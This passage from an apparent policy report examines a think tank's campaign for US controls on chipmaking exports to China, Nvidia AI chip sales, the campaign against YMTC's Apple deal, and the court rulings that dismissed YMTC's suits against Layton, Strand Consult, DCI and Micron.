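Some toolmakers have played down the likely loss. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". Wallace said much the same about KLA's customers. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes both men as evidence that toolmakers can do without China. But the two men's argument is hard to reconcile with CTT's. If Beijing is paying for more factories than the market needs, as CTT says, nobody would have a commercial reason to build the surplus ones elsewhere, and the toolmakers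 would lose those sales permanently.

### Foreign rivals and Chinese substitutes

If the United States acts alone, Chinese chipmakers can buy from suppliers in other countries. CTT's proposed ban on tools for legacy chips names only American companies. CTT asks Japan and the Netherlands to refuse licences for technology that is already controlled, but not to join the wider ban. Its sales analysis also leaves out Tokyo Electron, which competes with Lam and Applied and would be well placed to take their Chinese customers.

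There is evidence that this has already happened on a smaller scale. Between 2022 and 2024, American toolmakers' share of revenue from Chinese companies under US restrictions fell, while foreign toolmakers' sales to those companies grew by nearly 50%, according to California Insider's summary of the committee's findings, *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China’s Chipmaking Industry*.

Controls may also help Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese fab has little reason to risk an inferior domestic machine while it can buy from Lam, which a ban would prevent. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. The committee replies that Beijing set out to replace foreign machines in 2015, long before the broad controls, and would continue whatever Washington did. That is true of Beijing's spending, but controls can still change what Chinese fabs buy.

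The danger seems smallest in lithography. Ferry and Layton reported that a Chinese company expected to finish a machine for 28 nm chips by the end of 2023. Almost two years after that date, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China still had no commercially viable machine of the type used for such chips. So a ban would probably hurt Chinese chipmaking most in lithography, where ASML dominates and Washington most needs Dutch cooperation.

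### What Congress and BIS have done since

The committee's proposals were close to CTT's. It called for country-wide bans and licensing requirements on tools for advanced and foundational chips, including every machine that can process the large 300 mm wafers used in modern fabs. It argued that controls on named companies fail because Chinese firms can buy through affiliates or new companies not yet listed. Under the committee's definitions, the ban would not cover some tools for chips above 40 nm that CTT's would. But the committee wanted Washington to extend the ban to allied toolmakers if their governments refused to cooperate.

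The committee took its sales data from the toolmakers. It is unclear whether it used any of CTT's work. Others have reached similar conclusions, more because of concerns about artificial intelligence than about legacy chips. In the testimony *Export Control Loopholes*, McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, describes controls on chips and chipmaking equipment as critical to American leadership in AI.

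Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to all of China and cover the servicing of installed machines, as ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* explains. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' equipment. The Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) said on 5 December 2026 that lawmakers were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill and pass it before the year-end recess. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

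The Dutch government wants the act taken out of the defence bill. Its trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Germany, France and other EU countries have backed the Dutch. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, has an interest in disagreements between the allies, but the EU's trade commissioner has also objected publicly. There is no evidence that CTT had any part in the bill.

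BIS has been less ambitious. In August 2025 it ended an arrangement that let a handful of foreign chipmakers import most American equipment into their Chinese fabs without a licence. It said it would license what those fabs needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by companies already on it, though it is unclear whether this rule is still in force. Its 2026 announcements include no new general rule on chipmaking tools.

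### Nvidia and AI chips

CTT has said much less about AI chips. Layton lists a CTT event called "NVIDIA & the National Security Catastrophe", with Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, among the speakers. She dates it to 22 March 2022, more than six months before the first broad controls on AI chips, but nothing else confirms the date, and it is unclear what the speakers said. *Cash Over Country* mentions Nvidia only in passing, as one of several chip companies lobbying against further restrictions. But the presumption of denial it recommends would have applied to Nvidia's controlled chips.

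No known CTT statement addresses the H20 chip, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, or its successors, though one may exist. It is also unclear whether anyone from CTT signed the July 2025 letter in which former officials opposed H20 sales.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and longtime leader, wants American technology to spread as widely as possible. Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the sales take customers from Huawei and other Chinese chip designers and keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. Opponents argue that the chips strengthen China's AI industry, which they regard as a strategic threat. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* covers both arguments.

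US policy has moved towards Nvidia's position. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision that July. In January 2026 BIS dropped its presumption of denial for the more powerful H200 and similar chips and began reviewing applications case by case, subject to security conditions. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 such chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The gap shows why a count of approved applications, like CTT's figure for SMIC, can be a poor measure of how much BIS lets through.

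After BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips were needed.

In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that exports of the approved chips to China had so far been very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers under its own licences, but most of the chips the US had licensed for them had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). This weakens Huang's argument, because American sales can't keep China dependent on Nvidia if Beijing limits what its companies may buy. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had made a similar objection when Washington approved the H20.

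## The campaign against the memory-chip maker YMTC and the lawsuits that followed

YMTC makes flash memory chips, which keep a phone's photos and apps when the power is off. In March 2022 analysts and trade journalists reported that Apple was preparing to use YMTC's chips in the iPhone 14. CTT campaigned against the deal. By the end of the year Apple had dropped it and BIS had put YMTC on the Entity List. YMTC has since sued Layton, Strand Consult, DCI and Micron over CTT's publications.

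### The case against the Apple deal

CTT published its main report on the deal, *Silicon Sellout*, with the Coalition for a Prosperous America in June 2022. Layton and Ferry (2022) argue that YMTC has ties to the Chinese military, that someone could tamper with its chips, and that its subsidies would let it undercut other makers until one closed. They wanted Apple to drop the deal voluntarily and buy from Micron or one of five other suppliers. If Apple didn't, they wanted the US government to put YMTC on the Entity List, stop it from shipping chips to Apple, and block imports of Apple products containing YMTC chips.

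Layton and Ferry's claims about ownership and subsidy are the best supported. YMTC's owners include a national chip investment fund, the university-controlled Tsinghua Unigroup and an investment group from Hubei province. They cite a White House supply-chain review for the estimate that YMTC had received $24 billion in subsidies. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that opposed sanctions on YMTC, accepted that this economic criticism was "fair".

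The predictions Layton and Ferry base on the subsidies are weaker. They cite a forecast by the research firm Yole that YMTC's share of the flash market, then about 3%, would reach 13% by 2027 and that prices could fall by half. They conclude that at least one maker would probably drop out, but the Yole chart they reprint shows all six established makers still in the market in 2027. They also say more than 24,000 American jobs are at risk, which is roughly the whole US memory workforce by their own estimate. They call Micron the only American memory maker left, although their list of alternative suppliers includes Western Digital, which is also American.

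They base their claim about military links on a December 2020 report by James Mulvenon, an analyst at the contractor SOS International, who found that YMTC executives and board members were helping to modernise China's armed forces. Their footnote cites an article that Layton herself wrote for Forbes. The Pentagon has since designated YMTC a Chinese military company, which gives the claim official support. The Internet Governance Project acknowledged that a company in the same group supplies China's armed forces, but compared this to Google's and Microsoft's business with the Pentagon. The comparison is weak because the worry in Washington is about which military the company serves.

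### Spyware and kill switches

Layton and Ferry have much less evidence for tampering, and they offer no example of a doctored YMTC chip. They write that YMTC chips "equipped with spyware" could send data from Apple devices to Beijing, and that the Chinese government could use a hidden "kill switch" to shut devices down. Their main precedent is Bloomberg's 2018 story that Chinese agents had planted tiny spy chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Apple and Amazon denied the story. Layton and Ferry also describe a scene from a novel in which doctored Chinese chips ground American fighter jets.

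Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NOTUS that memory chips like YMTC's pose less of a risk of mass data collection. He said spies have used chips with secret components against particular people, but a chip that steals data must also be able to transmit it, and adding that ability to millions of chips would be expensive.

The Internet Governance Project made a more detailed objection. An iPhone has a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, which manages the keys that encrypt stored data. The project argued that if a flash chip had malicious circuits in it, the Secure Enclave would detect an error and stop responding, and the phone would probably get stuck restarting.

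This answers the fear of spying better than the fear of sabotage, since an attacker who stops a phone from restarting has still disabled it. The project replied that investigators would easily trace the fault to China and YMTC would lose its contract. That would deter a company in peacetime but might not deter a government at war.

The project also accused US industry of promoting protectionism "by wrapping themselves in the flag", a criticism it directed at Rubio, his fellow Republican Michael McCaul and the American memory industry. It did not mention CTT. It argued that a subsidised competitor is a trade problem, and that calling consumer flash memory critical to national security recasts it as a security problem. *Silicon Sellout* is open to the same criticism, since its strongest evidence concerns subsidies while its most alarming passages concern spyware. But a government can have good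 reasons to worry about depending on one country for a basic component, even if Micron would profit from the remedy.

### The order of events in 2022

- **March:** News of the possible deal spreads. Rubio then writes to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about the "tremendous risks" of doing business with YMTC.
- **May:** The Information reports that BIS is considering limits on sales of chipmaking tools to YMTC.
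- **June:** CTT publishes *Silicon Sellout*.
- **September:** Rubio tells the Financial Times that Apple is "playing with fire" and threatens it with unprecedented federal scrutiny.
- **7 October:** BIS issues its controls on advanced chipmaking, which cover tools for making flash memory with 128 or more layers, the type Apple had been testing. It also puts YMTC on the Unverified List, a register of foreign companies whose use of American goods it has been unable to check.
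- **October:** Apple suspends its plans to buy from YMTC.
- **December:** BIS moves YMTC to the Entity List.

YMTC says it lost customers "shortly after" the CTT report and because of it. The order of events fits that claim, but it fits at least as well with Apple responding to Rubio or BIS. The October rules alone gave Apple a strong reason to withdraw, because they threatened YMTC's ability to keep making the chips. Rubio's letter and the news of BIS's plans both came before *Silicon Sellout*, which cites them.

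Looking only at 2022 could also understate CTT's influence. Layton called for YMTC's listing in 2020, before McCaul and Senator Bill Hagerty asked the Commerce Department for it in July 2021. Rubio appeared at a CTT event in February 2020. He or his staff may have read CTT's work on YMTC, but no known letter, email or statement shows that they used it, or that anyone at Apple did.

### Three lawsuits

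| Court | Filed | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of California | June 2024 | Strand Consult and Layton; DCI from November 2024 | DCI dismissed in May 2025; the rest dismissed in favour of Denmark in September 2025 |
| District of Columbia | June 2025 | Micron and DCI | Dismissed on 13 August 2026: not commercial speech |
| District of Columbia | October 2025 | Strand Consult and Layton | Dismissed on 13 August 2026: no jurisdiction |

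YMTC first sued Layton and Strand Consult for defamation in California. The defendants threatened to invoke a state law that lets people sued over public speech seek an early dismissal and recover their legal fees. YMTC then replaced the defamation claims with a claim under the Lanham Act, a federal law against false advertising, and added DCI as a defendant.

The California court never decided whether CTT's statements were true. In May 2025 it ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the defendants. YMTC objected that only DCI had raised that defence, and in September the court agreed that Layton and Strand Consult had given it up. But it refused to transfer the case to Washington and held that Denmark was the better place for a dispute about work done there by Danish residents. It dismissed the suit on condition that Layton and Strand Consult accepted legal papers in Denmark and did not argue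 that YMTC had sued too late.

### Why YMTC lost to Micron

Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided both Washington cases. In *Yangtze Memory Technologies, Inc. v. Micron Technology, Inc.* (2026), he ruled on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before anyone has to prove anything. At that stage the judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so when Nichols wrote that Micron had funded CTT and that the website was a front, he was restating YMTC's complaint. He did not decide who paid for CTT or whether its publications were accurate.

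Nichols first asked whether YMTC had standing, meaning a real injury that the defendants had plausibly helped to cause and that a court could remedy. YMTC alleged that losing Apple had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which Nichols found was plainly an injury. DCI argued that more prominent sources had given the same warnings. Nichols replied that DCI's conduct needed to be only one cause among several, and that some of the sources DCI cited appeared after Apple had pulled back. He added that YMTC would probably need more evidence of cause at a later stage, so his ruling on standing does not establish that CTT caused YMTC to lose the Apple deal.

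The outcome of the case depended on whether CTT's publications were commercial speech, which in US law mainly proposes a sale and has less constitutional protection than political speech. YMTC accepted that the Lanham Act covers only commercial speech. It complained of four passages in *Silicon Sellout* about tampering and one sentence in a January 2021 CTT blog post that associated YMTC with a Social Security scam, identity theft and cyber extortion.

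Nichols applied two definitions of commercial speech. The first covers speech that relates "solely" to the economic interests of the speaker and the audience. Neither the blog post nor *Silicon Sellout* met this definition, because the post urged the Trump administration to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, and most of *Silicon Sellout* dealt with foreign policy risks and possible government responses.

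The second definition covers speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Here Nichols used three considerations from *Bolger*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about leaflets that a condom maker wanted to post to the public:

1. **Is it an advertisement?** He found that the blog post was a warning to the government and the report was a policy paper.
2. **Does it refer to a specific product?** The blog post mentioned chips with particular numbers of layers, but only to illustrate YMTC's growth. He doubted that the report's references to "YMTC chips" in general were specific enough.
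3. **Did the speaker have an economic motive?** Micron might have had one, he wrote, but a motive alone could not turn a policy publication into commercial speech.

He concluded that both publications were political advocacy. By that reasoning, proving that Micron had paid for both in full would not have helped YMTC.

Nichols also refused to let YMTC revise its complaint, because no new description of the publications could make them commercial. *Micron Scores Complete Dismissal of Lanham Act Case*, by Micron's law firm Hueston Hennigan, says the suit was dismissed "with prejudice", meaning that YMTC cannot bring the claim again. The opinion does not contain that phrase, but the refusal to allow a revised complaint suggests the same outcome. Unless an appeal revives the case, YMTC can't use it to demand the contracts and emails that might settle who controlled CTT.

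### Criticism of the ruling

Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who specialises in advertising law, thinks Nichols defined commercial speech too narrowly. Tushnet (2026), in *anti-Chinese memory chips blog & report weren't commercial speech*, accepts that applying the Lanham Act too broadly could suppress valuable speech. But she warns that applying it too narrowly lets false advertisers "launder claims" through speakers who appear to have nothing to sell. If the funding allegations are true, a report urging Apple to drop YMTC and buy from suppliers like Micron looks like commercial speech to her.

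She objects most to the word "solely", because almost any subject can now become political and a company could protect a false claim about a competitor by surrounding it with policy advice. She also finds it "bizarre" that criticism of one named company's chips might not count as a reference to a specific product. She notes that some of the leaflets in *Bolger* promoted condoms in general.

Tushnet's other main disagreement with Nichols concerns *Ariix*, an earlier appeals court case about a guide to nutritional supplements. Nichols did not follow it, reasoning that a product guide is much more commercial than CTT's reports. Tushnet replies that the important fact in *Ariix* was the allegation that a company secretly controlled the guide that praised it, which is close to what YMTC alleged about Micron.

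Nichols was right that *Silicon Sellout* is mostly addressed to the government, since all eight of its policy options are for officials or Congress to carry out. But he underplayed its opening request, that a customer change suppliers. The Coalition for Prosperous America's press release, *New CPA/CTT Report Highlights Dangers of Potential Apple Memory Chip Deal*, was even more direct. In it, Ferry called for companies like Apple to "buy American not Chinese", and the coalition described Micron as the last American-owned memory maker. YMTC did not sue over the press release.

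Tushnet's approach has a drawback too. If hidden funding by a competitor were enough to make a policy paper commercial, companies could bring false-advertising suits against many of the think tanks that criticise them, and those think tanks would have to pay to defend their work even when it was accurate.

### Why YMTC lost to Layton

YMTC sued Layton and Strand Consult again the day after the California court closed its case. Judge Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Yangtze Memory Technologies Co., Ltd. v. Strand Consult Aps* (2026) that he had no jurisdiction over them. The California judge had already decided that a court in Washington, D.C., would lack jurisdiction, and YMTC appeared to be barred from reopening the question with arguments it could have made the first time.

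Nichols considered the new arguments anyway. YMTC's best one relied on the terms of use on CTT's website, which sent legal disputes to courts in the District of Columbia. But the terms covered only disputes about the terms themselves or about "Your use of the Site", and YMTC was complaining about what other people had read there. It was also not enough that people in Washington could open the website, and YMTC had not answered the objection that its complaint did not specifically allege any business that Layton or Strand Consult did in the city.

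Layton and Strand Consult also asked Nichols to punish YMTC and its lawyers for filing the case. Strand had told NOTUS that the original suit was meant to bankrupt critics with legal fees. Nichols refused the request. He wrote that no binding decision had settled whether YMTC could raise its new arguments, and that the company had disclosed the California dismissal in its complaint. He thought the timing of its filings could be "strategic, rather than malicious". Nichols did not find that YMTC had acted in bad faith, but two years of litigation in two American courts is still a heavy burden for a small Danish consultancy.

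This dismissal was without prejudice, so YMTC can still sue in Denmark. It is unclear whether the company has done so, or whether it has appealed against either Washington ruling. The usual deadline for an appeal passed in mid-September 2026.

YMTC and Micron are also fighting over patents, in two disputes that don't depend on what CTT published. *China's YMTC wins patent battle against Micron in ongoing 3-year legal war* (Uko, 2026) reports that a Munich court granted YMTC two injunctions in September 2026 and that Micron has appealed. Micron accuses YMTC of hiring Micron's engineers and patenting Micron's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron lawsuit claims Chinese memory maker YMTC poached its engineers*.

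### Apple returns to Chinese memory

Apple became interested in Chinese memory again in 2026, this time because of a shortage. According to Constantin (2026), in *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*, chipmakers had shifted production towards AI data centres, and memory prices had quadrupled by June, when Apple was seeking US approval to buy from CXMT. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory a device uses while switched on. Apple tested the chips in iPhones and MacBooks and hoped to use them in some devices sold in China, according to China Economic Review's *Apple testing CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks* (2026).

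The shortage is the opposite of the glut that Layton and Ferry feared. It doesn't prove them wrong, because US controls may have held back YMTC's growth and nobody in 2022 was forecasting an AI boom on this scale. But *Silicon Sellout* hardly considered the danger of relying on a few established suppliers, which is now easy to see.

Seven members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Cook on 29 July, asking him to keep CXMT and YMTC chips out of all Apple products in every market. They argued that Apple's approval would encourage other buyers, and that a chip approved for China could soon go into phones everywhere. They also noted that CXMT was in some cases charging more than its foreign competitors. They wrote that Apple had considered YMTC in 2022 and, "after congressional scrutiny, thought better of it". This somewhat supports the view that Congress mattered more than CTT, though senators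 have an obvious interest in crediting Congress, and their source was a press report.

Micron has openly opposed Apple's plan. *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026) reports that both companies have lobbied the Trump administration. Micron argues that subsidised Chinese competitors would undermine investment in American factories, while Apple has reportedly pointed to Micron's high profit margins and its preference for AI customers, according to *Chinese Memory Chips Put Apple Under Senate Pressure* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. Micron's argument is much the same as the economic half of *Silicon Sellout*, but this time Micron is making it under its own name.

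Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in August that the administration was "not in favor" of the purchases, but he may be unable to stop them. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Apple needs a licence to share the product information required for a customised chip, but not to buy standard ones. Apple's chief operating officer has said that it customises memory very little. CXMT may not have enough chips to sell in any case, according to *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* (Yang, 2026). It is unclear what has happened to the talks since early September.

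### The federal purchasing ban

In December 2022 BIS put YMTC on the Entity List, and Congress passed Section 5949 of the annual defence bill, which bans federal agencies from buying products that contain YMTC or CXMT chips. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027. It does not stop Apple from using the chips in products for other customers, but Apple would have to keep them out of anything it sells to the government.

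No evidence has emerged that CTT helped to write or promote Section 5949. The ban also covers SMIC, so it targets the same three companies that Layton had asked BIS to list in 2020. But they were among China's best-known chipmakers, so anyone drafting such a ban would probably have chosen them. *Silicon Sellout*, published six months before the ban passed, did not include a federal purchasing ban among its eight options.
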